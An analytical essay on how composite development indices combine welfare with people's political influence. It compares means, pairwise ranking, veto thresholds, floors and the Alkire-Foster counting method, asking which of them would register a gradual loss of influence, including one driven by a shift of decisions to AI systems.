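| Formula | Benin | Kuwait | Kuwait's price ÷ Benin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, logged income | $388 | $5,766 | 15 |
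| Geometric mean, logged income | $339 | $5,941 | 18 |
| Chakravarty index, unlogged income | $323 | $1,038 | 3 |

Most of the narrowing comes from dropping the logarithm. Rodríguez objected to this, saying that Ravallion had given no ethical reason for treating income like the other dimensions. There is also a practical drawback, since *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. It proposed identifying the assumptions responsible for each problem and building an index without them.

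For an index of welfare and influence, the logarithm drops out, which makes the comparison easier. The next table gives the welfare gain needed to offset each unit of a small loss of influence when the two have equal weights.

| Welfare | Influence | Arithmetic mean | Chakravarty index, r = ½ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In a prosperous country where people have little say, the geometric mean best protects their remaining influence. In a poor country with lively local democracy, it gives the least protection of the three. A gain of 0.01 in welfare there would offset a loss of about 0.04 in influence. Influence would be given a low value there for the same reason that years of life were in Zimbabwe.

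Whether partial offsetting is a fault depends on the country. Villagers without clean water might reasonably give up some of their meetings to get it. But if influence is hard to win back, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, a formula that penalizes the first losses lightly and later ones more heavily may protect influence too late.

### Units and zeros

Measurement theory provides a separate argument for the geometric mean. Income has a true zero, since having no income means zero in every currency, but it has no natural unit, since the choice between dollars and thousands of dollars is arbitrary. Quantities with these two properties are on a ratio scale. The economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch showed in 2004 that when indicators are on separate ratio scales, and a few mild further conditions hold, only a weighted geometric mean gives a ranking that does not depend on the choice of units.

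Consider two towns, and let an index combine income with the number of binding local votes held each year.

| | Income (thousands of dollars) | Votes per year | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 30 | 4 | 34 | 120 |
| Town B | 20 | 8 | 28 | 160 |

Town A has the higher sum. If income is recorded in tens of thousands of dollars, the sums become 7 and 10, and Town B is ahead even though nothing in either town has changed. The products become 12 and 16. Town B has the higher product in either unit, so it also has the higher geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. Changing a unit multiplies every country's geometric mean by the same number, so it can't alter their order.

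Normalisation is meant to solve the problem of units, but its bounds are also arbitrary. With the geometric mean, only the choice of minimum affects the ranking. Raising an indicator's maximum divides every country's score by the same factor, provided no country is above the maximum, so the order stays the same. An index builder could therefore scale influence up to an ideal democracy or only up to the best country in the sample and get the same ranking.

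Zimbabwe's case shows how much the minimum still matters under both means, and that the HDI does not fully meet Ebert and Welsch's condition. UNDP calls its minimums "natural zeros", but a life expectancy of 20 years is not zero, and UNDP has already changed the minimum for income. The theorem supports multiplying raw quantities that have true zeros, but gives much less support to multiplying scores calculated by subtracting a chosen minimum.

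Influence is a harder case because researchers often have to measure it by asking experts to rate countries on a scale with no true zero. Suppose experts rate influence from 1 to 7. One country has a welfare score of 0.9 and a rating of 3, and another has a welfare score of 0.5 and a rating of 5. Multiplying the two gives 2.7 and 2.5, so the first country leads. If the experts had labelled the same seven steps from 0 to 6, the products would be 1.8 and 2.0, and the second country would lead. To apply Ebert and Welsch's argument to influence, an index builder would need a measure with a true zero, such as the share of public decisions that a popular vote can overturn.

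An index with a real zero would still face Anand's objection about scores of zero. UNDP has also run into this problem outside the Gender Inequality Index, when adjusting the HDI for inequality. That adjustment uses a geometric mean across individuals, some of whom never went to school, so UNDP adds one year of schooling to everyone before calculating inequality. This keeps the formula working, but the result depends on how much schooling is added.

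### Subtracting a penalty for uneven scores

The Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto avoid multiplication altogether. Their index starts from the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread between a country's scores. They first rescale each indicator so that the average across countries is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries spread around that average, is 10. For each country, let M be the mean of its rescaled scores and S their standard deviation. Then:

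Mazziotta-Pareto index = M − S² ÷ M

For indicators where a high value is bad, such as measures of poverty, the penalty is added instead of subtracted. A country with the same score on every indicator has no spread, so it gets no penalty. The table tracks a country that starts at the average on both welfare and influence.

| | Welfare | Influence | M | S | Penalty | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
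| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Later | 115 | 95 | 105 | 10 | 0.95 | 104.05 |
| Extreme case | 130 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 9 | 91 |

In the "Later" row, influence has dropped by half a standard deviation, but the index still rises by four points. The arithmetic mean gains five points, and the penalty removes less than one of them. The penalty becomes serious only when the gap between welfare and influence is very wide, as in the extreme case, where welfare is three standard deviations above the average and influence is three below.

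Mazziotta and Pareto describe their method as non-compensatory, but it allows partial offsetting, because a large enough gain in welfare can offset a moderate loss of influence. With two indicators, the formula is exactly 2 × welfare × influence ÷ (welfare + influence), the harmonic mean that Anand preferred for comparing women with men. It is stricter than the geometric mean for any given pair of positive scores. In practice, rescaling the indicators makes it less strict, because scores such as 115 and 95 are close in proportion and so count as nearly balanced.

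The penalty has two practical advantages. A publisher can print it beside the mean, so readers see how many points a country lost for having uneven scores. A country with zero raw influence also still gets a sensible score, because zero on the original indicator becomes a positive number on the new scale.

The rescaling creates a more serious problem for tracking influence over time. If statisticians recalculate the average and standard deviation every year, and people everywhere lose the same amount of influence over ten years, the world average falls by that amount and every country keeps its old rescaled score and index value. A general shift of decisions from people to AI systems could take roughly this form. An index that includes influence would need Mazziotta and Pareto's adjusted version, which uses fixed bounds to allow comparisons over time.

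### Nothing to average

None of these formulas would make the HDI reflect a loss of influence, because the index has no dimension for influence. UNDP has tended to create separate indices for new subjects, as it did for political freedom and women's empowerment in the 1990s and again in its 2026 report, which introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. Countries with low HDIs average 0.62 on that index and countries with very high HDIs average 0.61, although the two groups have different strengths. If UNDP had made it a fourth dimension of the HDI, the scores of rich and poor countries would have moved closer together, and readers of the headline score would not have known why.

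## The case for ranking countries by pairwise comparison

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and their variants all take account of the size of a gain, so a large enough rise in welfare can offset at least some loss of influence. Pairwise ranking counts only which country is ahead on each indicator. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, both then at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that most index builders should use this kind of rule because of what those builders mean by a weight.

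The OECD handbook takes the same view. This isn't independent support, since Munda supplied the material for its chapter on aggregation and Nardo was one of its main authors.

### What a weight means

*Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) and *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) both say that weights commonly represent the relative importance of each indicator.

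In an arithmetic mean, however, the ratio of two weights is a trade-off rate, and Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, showed that this rate depends on the units. Their example index combines national income with the percentage of species under protection. If its builder decides that €100 million of extra income makes up for one percentage point fewer protected species, the weight on species must be 100 million times the weight on income. In a country of a million people, €100 million is €100 per head. If the builder switches to income per head, the ratio must therefore fall from 100 million to 100, even though the builder values species as much as before.

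Normalisation reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. Among the three countries in the example, the highest total income is €100 billion and the highest income per head is €32,000. If the builder divides each country's figure by the highest one, the €100 million becomes 0.001 and the €100 becomes about 0.003, so the weight on income relative to species still has to be about three times as large in one version as in the other.

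The trade-off method, as Munda and Nardo call it, is a consistent way to set weights for an arithmetic mean. The builder describes two countries that differ on only two indicators, and adjusts one figure until people consider the countries equally good. Each judgement fixes the ratio between two weights, so an index with eight indicators needs seven judgements, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1. The method is laborious and assumes that the scores are exact, which may be why builders often ask people how important each indicator is instead.

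Munda and Nardo conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance must use a non-compensatory rule, and they returned to the subject in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (2009). But a builder who is willing to ask people how much welfare would make up for a given loss of influence can keep the arithmetic mean. Calling influence more important than income also has no obvious meaning without saying how much of each is at stake. Pairwise ranking gives the claim a definite meaning, that being ahead on influence counts for more than being ahead on income.

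### The procedure on five countries

The method comes from the theory of voting, with indicators in place of voters and countries in place of candidates. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed comparing candidates in pairs in 1785, and John Kemeny, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick later worked out how to turn the comparisons into a full ranking. The OECD handbook therefore calls it the Condorcet-Kemeny-Young-Levenglick procedure. It has two steps:

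1. For each pair of countries, add up the weights of the indicators on which one beats the other. If they are level on an indicator, give each country half its weight.
2. For each possible ranking, add up the support for placing each country above every country listed after it. Choose the ranking with the highest total.

The handbook applies this to five countries and the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, each with a weight of 1/8. Finland beats Sweden on internet hosts, electricity use and university enrolment, so its support against Sweden is 3/8, or 0.375. Sweden wins on the other five and gets 0.625. The table shows the support for the country in each row against the country in each column.

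| | Finland | United States | Sweden | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | – | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| United States | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Sweden | 0.625 | 0.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | – | 0.75 |
| South Korea | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | – |

The ranking United States, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea has total support of 6.375. The United States has support of 0.5, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.625 against the four countries below it, or 2.25 in all. Sweden has 2 against the three below it, Finland has 1.375 against the two below it, and Japan has 0.75 against South Korea.

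Three of the 120 possible rankings reach this total, and none exceeds it. All three put Sweden above Finland, with Japan fourth and South Korea fifth. They differ only in whether the United States comes first, second or third, because it ties with both Sweden and Finland. None of them puts Finland first, although it leads these five countries under the arithmetic mean.

Pairwise comparison needs only the order of countries on each indicator, so the builder doesn't have to normalise the data. This is an advantage when measuring influence, because renumbering the steps of an expert rating scale without changing their order can reverse a ranking based on a product, but it cannot change which of two countries has the higher rating.

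The drawback of the procedure is that it ignores how far ahead a country is. Technology made up 66.7% of South Korea's exports and 66.2% of the United States'. This tiny lead adds 1/8 to South Korea's support, as much as Finland gets for its enormous lead over South Korea in internet hosts. A small difference can also change the ranking. Sweden had about 4% more telephone lines per person than Finland. If Finland had been slightly ahead instead, the two countries would have tied at 0.5, and all six possible orders of the top three would have tied as well.

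One possible remedy in the OECD handbook is to give a lead more weight when it exceeds some percentage. The handbook warns that whoever builds the index would then have to choose both the percentage and the extra weight ad hoc.

### Cycles and missing countries

Majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three countries have the following places on three equally weighted indicators.

| | Health | Income | Influence |
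|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Country B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Country C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on health and income, B beats C on health and influence, and C beats A on income and influence. Three rankings tie for the most support, and each puts a different country first. Unequal weights can break the tie. If influence has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, the ranking with the most support is B, C, A, which is the order on influence alone. Cycles become more likely as the number of countries or indicators grows.

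The procedure can often resolve a cycle without changing the weights. In an example of Condorcet's with 60 indicators, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. The ranking B, C, A has the most support, with 104 pairwise judgments in its favor, against 100 for A, B, C. It keeps the two larger majorities and reverses the smallest, A's win over B.

But this makes the order of A and B depend on C. If C drops out of the list, perhaps because it stopped publishing data, A moves ahead of B by 33 to 27, although neither country has changed. The two means avoid this problem when the builder fixes the normalisation bounds in advance, because each country's score then depends only on its own figures.

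The OECD handbook accepts this weakness but argues that the main alternative from voting theory is worse. Under Jean-Charles de Borda's system, each country earns points for its place on each indicator. In the handbook's example, Borda's points rank four countries in the order A, B, C, D, but when D is removed, the order of the other three becomes C, B, A. The Condorcet procedure produces such reversals less often. It also has local stability, which means that if the list is cut down to a set of consecutively ranked countries, their order stays the same.

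Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting rules, implies that no method of ranking can have every desirable property. Finding the best-supported ranking is a more practical problem. Ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so for longer lists a computer has to search for the best ranking without checking them all.

### Seven small gains against one large loss

An index builder can use pairwise ranking to detect masking by comparing a country with its own past, treating two years as if they were two countries. This can also reveal a fall in influence that affected every country equally, which would not change their order in a single year's ranking.

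Pairwise comparison works well when one large gain would otherwise hide several small losses. Suppose an index has three equally weighted indicators: income, people's say over government and their say at work. Over ten years, income rises from 0.40 to 0.90, and each measure of influence falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The arithmetic mean rises from 0.53 to 0.63. Pairwise comparison ranks the earlier year higher because it scores better on two of the three indicators, and the ranking would be the same if income had risen to 1.00.

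The result is very different when influence has one indicator and welfare has seven, with all eight weighted at 1/8. Suppose every welfare indicator rises from 0.60 to 0.62 over ten years, while influence falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

| Rule | Ten years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise support | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Both means fall, even the one that allows full offsetting, so a reader of the headline score would see that something had gone wrong. The pairwise comparison instead ranks the present well above the past, although people have lost five sixths of their measured influence. A non-compensatory rule prevents the size of the welfare gains from making up for this loss, but the number of gains still can.

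The number of indicators depends partly on convenience. If an index builder replaces one measure of health with three, a country with better health can win on three indicators instead of one. The OECD handbook assumes that each indicator provides separate evidence. But health, schooling and income tend to rise together, so seven indicators of welfare may all reflect the same growing economy. Because good data on influence are scarce, an index is more likely to have too many indicators of welfare than too many of influence.

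Weighting by dimension helps. If influence has half the total weight and the seven welfare indicators share the other half, the two years in the table tie. If one of the welfare indicators had also fallen, the earlier year would win by 8/14 to 6/14. But a fall in influence alone can produce no more than a tie, because the handbook advises that no dimension should have more than half the weight. Above that level, one dimension could settle every comparison by itself. And if an index has only two equally weighted scores, one for welfare and one for influence, the comparison is a tie whenever they move in opposite directions, however small or large the loss of influence.

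### The veto threshold

The ELECTRE methods, a family of techniques for decisions with several criteria, bring size back in at one point. As Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) explain in *Electre Methods*, they rest on two tests, called concordance and non-discordance. Before accepting that option A is at least as good as option B, an analyst checks that:

- the indicators on which A is at least as good as B have enough combined weight, for example 0.60
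- A is not behind B on any indicator by as much as that indicator's veto threshold

Suppose the veto threshold for influence is 0.20. In the example with seven welfare indicators, the claim that the present is at least as good as the past has a combined weight of 7/8, or 0.875, so it passes the concordance test. But influence has fallen by 0.50, which exceeds the threshold, so the claim is vetoed. The opposite claim, that the past was at least as good as the present, has a weight of 0.125 and fails the concordance test. The analyst therefore can't rank either year above the other.

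Calling the two years incomparable is better than reporting a seven-to-one win for the present, because anyone who asks why has to look at the separate figures, which clearly show the loss of influence. This approach is less useful to a publisher who needs a complete ranking, because any two countries with very different levels of influence may also be impossible to rank.

ELECTRE methods can also use thresholds to allow for imprecise data, as *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* describes. If the analyst treats differences of less than 0.03 as no difference, the seven welfare gains of 0.02 no longer count as gains. The past is then at least as good as the present on all eight indicators, so it outranks the present. In some versions, an objection gains strength gradually. If it starts at a difference of 0.05 and becomes a full veto at 0.20, a fall of 0.125 in influence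 has half the strength of a veto.

Somebody still has to choose the veto threshold, which is how large a loss of influence must be before no number of welfare gains can outweigh it. That choice makes sense only if differences on the influence scale have a clear meaning, so a veto gives up part of the advantage of needing only the order of countries. It still requires less than an arithmetic mean, which needs an exchange rate that applies to every gain and loss, however small.

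The choice of comparison year matters as well. Suppose influence falls by 0.05 a year for ten years, from 0.60 to 0.10, while the seven welfare indicators edge upwards. If the analyst compares each year with the one before, every fall is far below the veto threshold of 0.20, and each new year wins by seven to one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes losses of roughly this kind, in steps too small to attract much attention. Comparing every year with the starting year would trigger the veto in the fourth year, when influence reaches 0.40. But in a country where influence starts at 0.15, people could lose all of it without triggering the veto in any comparison, because the threshold limits the size of a loss but sets no minimum level of influence.

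## The case for minimum scores and counted shortfalls

A minimum level of influence protects people who have too little influence to benefit from a veto threshold. This approach treats some dimensions as requirements that a surplus elsewhere cannot replace. An index builder can apply it by scoring each country on its worst dimension, by withholding or capping the score of a country that falls below a set level, or by counting how many people fall short and on how many dimensions.

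### Necessary conditions

In *Social science concepts*, the political scientist Gary Goertz (2006) contrasts two ways to build a concept. In one, a case must have every component to fall under the concept. In the other, which he calls family resemblance, a case needs only enough of the components, and one can substitute for another.

Goertz thinks the formula should match the concept. One example in his *Exercises* (2022) is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates political systems with the help of country experts. V-Dem calls elections the "sine qua non" of democracy, but its diagram joins the other components to elections with plus signs. Goertz argues that if elections are necessary, the plus signs should be multiplication signs, so that a country scoring zero on elections scores zero overall.

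The minimum is stricter than multiplication. Goertz notes that the lower of two scores is never above their geometric mean. The minimum, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean all belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Low scores count more when the power p is lower. The table applies the formula to the country whose welfare rose from 0.60 to 0.80 while its influence fell from 0.60 to 0.50.

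| Power p | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| −2 | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −10 | | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Approaching −∞ | Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In this country, the score hides the loss of influence until the power drops to about −2. Welfare stops making any difference only at the bottom of the table.

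Whether an index should require influence depends partly on what its builder says it measures. Few people would call a country without elections a democracy, but many would say such a country can have a high standard of living. A builder who treats influence as necessary should therefore give the index a name that implies it, such as "index of how well people live and govern themselves".

Another argument is that some conditions are unacceptable however good the rest of a person's life is. In *Rethinking Human Security*, King and Murray (2002) set a threshold for each key domain of well-being and count anyone who falls below any one of them as living in "generalized poverty". In a passage that Goertz reprints, they argue that few people would call someone secure who was going to be tortured four times in the next year, however high her income. Goertz also describes a study of prisoners of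 war that rated captors on six kinds of abuse, including execution, torture and hazardous labour, and gave each captor the worst of the six ratings. Its author chose this rule because any one of these abuses is a war crime, so decent food can't make up for executions.

Losing political influence is rarely as terrible as torture, so the better case for a minimum may be within the influence dimension, where one indicator can be worthless without another. Skaaning and colleagues claim that once a country has an electorate, giving more people the vote is irrelevant unless elections are competitive. Similarly, if turnout scores 0.90 but the power of elected officials scores 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.50. The minimum, 0.10, better reflects how much influence people have.

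### Scoring a country by its worst dimension

The minimum needs no explicit weights. King and Murray claim the same advantage for their thresholds, but Goertz replies that they are in fact weighting each domain. With the minimum, the choice of scale largely takes the place of weights. Suppose a country scores 0.60 on welfare and 0.50 on influence, where an influence score of 1 means an ideal democracy. If the index builder instead sets the top of the influence scale at the best real country, which reaches 0.80 of the ideal, the influence score becomes 0.625. Welfare is now the lowest score, so a small loss of influence no longer affects the index.

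The minimum score also includes the full measurement error of the worst dimension. If expert estimates of influence can be wrong by 0.10 and influence is clearly the lowest dimension, the minimum can also be wrong by 0.10, while the same error changes the arithmetic mean of two dimensions by only 0.05. Errors also lower the minimum on average. Suppose the true value of every dimension is 0.60 and each measurement is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, independently of the others. The minimum is then 0.55 three times out of four with two dimensions, and in all but one case in 1,024 with ten.

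A third problem is that the minimum ignores every improvement outside the worst dimension. European water policy has had this problem for years. Under the European Union's Water Framework Directive, a lake or river that fails any one of several standards is not in good status, a rule the European Environmental Bureau (2023) calls "one out, all out". According to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*, only 39.6% of the EU's surface waters had good ecological status in 2021. This figure doesn't distinguish waters that failed one standard from waters that failed them all.

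Britain kept the directive after leaving the EU, and in England only 14% of rivers had good ecological status in 2019. The number of water bodies in good status had not risen since full reporting began in 2009, but a review led by the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (UKCEH, 2025) found that the variety of invertebrates, fish, plants and algae in rivers had increased over recent decades. Andrew Johnson, who led the review, estimates that over 54% of English rivers would reach good status under an audit of biodiversity. He also thinks the directive steers money towards reducing phosphates when tackling metals might do more for wildlife.

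The rule does not explain all of the difference between 14% and 54%, because the audit would also change what inspectors measure, and Johnson says that like-for-like comparisons are difficult. A defender of the rule could also argue that a river with too much of a harmful chemical isn't in good condition, however many species live in it. But a government that reduced nine pollutants out of ten would get no credit. An index of welfare and influence could likewise give no credit to a country that halved its child deaths.

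Passing every test also gets harder as tests are added. If a river has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is about 35%. Goertz observes that scholars tend to require every component when the list is short, and only a certain number of them when it is long. The minimum therefore suits an index with two or three dimensions better than one with dozens of indicators.

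### Ways to soften the minimum

One way to give credit for other improvements is to rank countries by their worst dimension first and use the next worst to break ties. Economists call this rule leximin.

| Country | Welfare | Influence | Minimum | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2nd |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3rd |
| C | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1st |

Country A now ranks above B, which seems right given its much higher welfare. But C still ranks above A because its lowest score is 0.02 higher, even though A is 0.48 ahead on welfare. Exact ties are also rare in real data, so the second-worst dimension would seldom count. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 creates more ties. All three countries then have a minimum of 0.40, and the order becomes A, B, C, so C drops from first to last. The new order is reasonable if nobody can measure influence precisely enough to tell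 0.40 from 0.42.

A simpler remedy is to publish the arithmetic mean together with the minimum. In the country from the first table, the mean rises while the minimum falls, so a reader sees both the overall gain and the decline in at least one dimension. The publisher should also name the worst dimension, since a minimum of 0.50 could just as easily come from health. The river scientists similarly proposed running their biodiversity audit alongside the directive's assessments.

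### Floors and caps

A floor is a minimum score that a dimension must reach regardless of the others. Above the floor, gains in one dimension can still offset losses in another. V-Dem combined an index with floors in its 2017 classification of political systems, which Goertz quotes. To count as a democracy, a country had to score above 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index and above 2 on separate indicators for multiparty elections and for free and fair elections. V-Dem set no floors for the other prerequisites of democracy, so that strengths in one area could balance weaknesses in another.

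Goertz asks whether adding these floors amounts to criticising the index, since a measure that worked properly would not need them. Adding them does show that a score of 0.5 can't guarantee real elections. An index of welfare and influence that used either mean would have the same weakness.

When a country scores below the minimum on one component, the publisher can withhold its overall score or cap it. If the minimum for influence is 0.30 and the cap is 0.50, a country that scores 0.90 on welfare but less than 0.30 on influence can score at most 0.50 overall.

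| Influence | Arithmetic mean | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.31 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| 0.29 | 0.595 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first 0.29 of lost influence lowers the country's score by 0.145 points, and the next 0.02 lowers it by another 0.105. A government just above the floor would therefore have a strong incentive to dispute the data. Once the cap applies, influence can fall from 0.29 to 0.10 without changing the score, so the cap itself hides a loss.

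A sliding cap avoids both problems. For example, the publisher could rule that a country's score may not exceed its influence by more than 0.30. With welfare at 0.90, this cap takes effect when influence drops to 0.30. The score does not jump there, and each further point of influence lost lowers it by a full point. But this version of the cap applies only when welfare exceeds influence by more than 0.60, so it would not affect the score of a poor country whose people have no say.

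Error bands are another way to deal with the jump. By 2016, V-Dem's classification treated almost 30% of countries as ambiguous, including 12% in the grey zone between democracy and autocracy. Goertz raises the possibility of a "cannot tell" category for such cases. If estimates of influence can be wrong by 0.05, a publisher with a floor of 0.30 could report a breach below 0.25, a pass above 0.35 and a warning in between. In a country where influence starts at 0.40 and falls by 0.02 a year, the warning would come in the third year and the confirmed breach in the eighth. If lost influence is hard to recover, people should treat the warning as a reason to act.

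Anyone who sets a minimum score also has to justify its level. King and Murray concede that thresholds are arbitrary, but point out that governments have a lot of experience with them, for example in deciding who qualifies for a programme. Income thresholds can draw on the cost of food and housing, but influence has no such obvious reference point. One candidate is the level at which people can still remove a government they oppose. The research organisation RAND has proposed thresholds for human participation, which raise the same question of where to set them.

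Publishers can at least show how much their results depend on the minimum score they choose. *When the Whole is Greater Than the Sum of its Parts*, a study of populist attitudes, comes with an online tool that recalculates the share of populists in a country under different thresholds. A similar tool for influence would let readers check whether a country passes only because the publisher set a low minimum.

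Even a well-chosen floor does not prevent losses above it. People's influence could fall from 0.90 to 0.31 while welfare gains kept the score steady. A publisher could add a veto on large falls from the level in a fixed starting year, which would catch this loss well before influence reached the floor.

### Counting people who fall short

The minimum and the floor usually work with national averages. If most people have a say and a minority has none, the average can look acceptable. Counting starts with individuals instead. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the best-known method, which Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, describe as having two kinds of cut-off:

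1. For each dimension, a cut-off decides whether a person is deprived, meaning that she falls short in that dimension.
2. A second cut-off applies across dimensions. Add up the weights of the dimensions in which the person is deprived, and count her as poor if the total reaches this cut-off.

The headline figure, the adjusted headcount ratio, is then:

adjusted headcount ratio = H × A

H is the share of people who are poor, and A is the average weighted share of deprivations among them. If 40% of people are poor and they are deprived in half of the dimensions on average, the ratio is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Because the ratio includes A, it rises when poor people become deprived in more dimensions, even if the number of poor people doesn't change.

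The best-known application is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP publishes with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative. It gives two health and two education indicators a weight of 1/6 each, and six living-standards indicators 1/18 each. A person is poor if the weights of her deprivations add up to at least 1/3. A household that has no electricity, cooks with wood and lacks safe drinking water reaches 3/18, so it isn't poor on this index unless it has other deprivations. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people in 108 countries, or 18.9% of their population. According to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), this is 51.5 million more than in the previous update.

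The global index doesn't cover influence, but its method is suited to measuring it. A surplus in one area cannot cancel a deprivation in another, so a millionaire with no political rights is still deprived of influence. Like pairwise ranking, the method also works with ordinal data, which put people in order without showing how far apart they are. In a working-paper version, Alkire and Foster (2016) interpret the adjusted headcount ratio as a measure of "unfreedom".

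### How a count can leave out lost influence

Suppose an index gives health, schooling and income a weight of 0.3 each and influence a weight of 0.1. It covers five people and uses the global index's cut-off of 1/3.

| | Health | Schooling | Income | Influence | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | deprived | deprived | | | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | | | deprived | deprived | 0.4 |
| Person 3 | | | | deprived | 0.1 |
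| Person 4 | | | | deprived | 0.1 |
| Person 5 | | | | | 0 |

Only the first two people are poor, so H is 0.40, A is 0.50 and the adjusted headcount ratio is 0.20. Persons 3 and 4 have no influence, but their totals of 0.1 are below the cut-off. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, explains that the method replaces the data of everyone who isn't poor with zeros. Being deprived only of influence therefore has no effect on the result. The warehouse worker who lives comfortably on a state payment but has lost all her leverage would not be counted, even if everyone in the country were in her position.

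Alkire and Foster have a good reason for ignoring people with few deprivations. If ten independent indicators each show 10% of people as deprived, counting everyone with at least one deprivation as poor would include 65% of the population, while requiring all ten would include almost nobody. An intermediate cut-off identifies people who have several problems at once, which is useful for an anti-poverty programme. But it's a poor way to detect a loss of influence that could happen while everything else is going well.

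An index builder can fix this by setting the second cut-off at or below the weight of influence. Giving influence the same weight as the other dimensions isn't enough by itself, because with four dimensions its weight would be 0.25, still below the cut-off of 1/3. The next table shows the result under each cut-off if Person 1 completes her schooling and she and Person 5 both lose their influence.

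| | Cut-off 1/3, before | Cut-off 1/3, after | Cut-off 1/10, before | Cut-off 1/10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people counted as poor (H) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average share of deprivations (A) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Adjusted headcount ratio | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Part of the ratio due to influence | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

All five people now lack influence, up from three. With the higher cut-off, the share of people counted as poor stays the same and the adjusted headcount ratio falls, so the country seems to have improved. The lower cut-off correctly raises the share to 100%, but the adjusted headcount ratio still falls slightly, because one person's gain in schooling subtracts 0.3 from the weighted total of deprivations and two people's loss of influence adds only 0.2. Counting prevents a person's surplus in one dimension from cancelling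 her deprivation in another, but it still lets a fall in deprivations in one dimension offset a rise in another. A publisher who wants to show the loss of influence needs to report the last row as well.

The lower cut-off also changes what the word "poor" means. It puts a comfortable person with no vote in the same category as someone who is hungry and out of school, although the hungry person still adds more to the ratio. A publisher could avoid the confusion by reporting how many people have at least one deprivation and keeping the word "poor" for those with several.

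The ratio also ignores how far someone is below a cut-off. If the cut-off for influence is 0.30, a person whose influence falls from 0.29 to 0.05 counts exactly as before. Alkire and Foster's family of measures includes versions that replace each deprivation with the gap as a share of the cut-off, here (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ 0.30, or 0.83. These versions would reflect the further loss, but they need an influence scale with meaningful distances and a true zero, so unlike the ratio, they don't work with ordinal ratings.

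King and Murray offer a way to account for future losses. They define human security as the number of future years a person can expect to live outside generalized poverty. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live and will stay healthy and prosperous throughout, but there is a 50% chance that people like her will permanently lose their influence in 20 years. Her expected years of security are 30 (half of 40 plus half of 20), whereas a count of her deprivations today would be zero. The measure is difficult to use because someone has to estimate the probability of that loss.

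## The case for reporting influence separately

Averages, pairwise rankings and floors all combine influence and welfare in one result. An index builder can instead report the two separately, by publishing an influence index beside a welfare index or a dashboard with no joint score. Either way, a gain in health or income cannot raise the figure for influence. UNDP tried a separate index three times in the 1990s and later abandoned all three.

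### The freedom indices of 1991 and 1992

When the HDI appeared in 1990, many readers asked why it left out political and civil freedom. UNDP's next report included a Human Freedom Index. *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress*, in The Christian Science Monitor, described it as a ranking of 88 nations by 40 indicators. UNDP took the ratings from Charles Humana's *World Human Rights Guide*, and the index gave a country one point for each of the 40 rights it respected.

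Mahbub ul Haq, the former Pakistani finance minister who led the work, said that high levels of development went with high levels of freedom. William Draper, the head of UNDP, wrote in the foreword to UNDP (1991) that the views were the team's own and not necessarily those of member governments.

Some governments objected to the index. A draft General Assembly resolution asked UNDP to suspend it, along with its other work on political freedoms, because the Assembly had never given UNDP a clear mandate for it. A revised draft used milder wording, referring to delegations' "divergent views". The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *United Nations Development Programme human development report* (1991), without a vote on 20 December.

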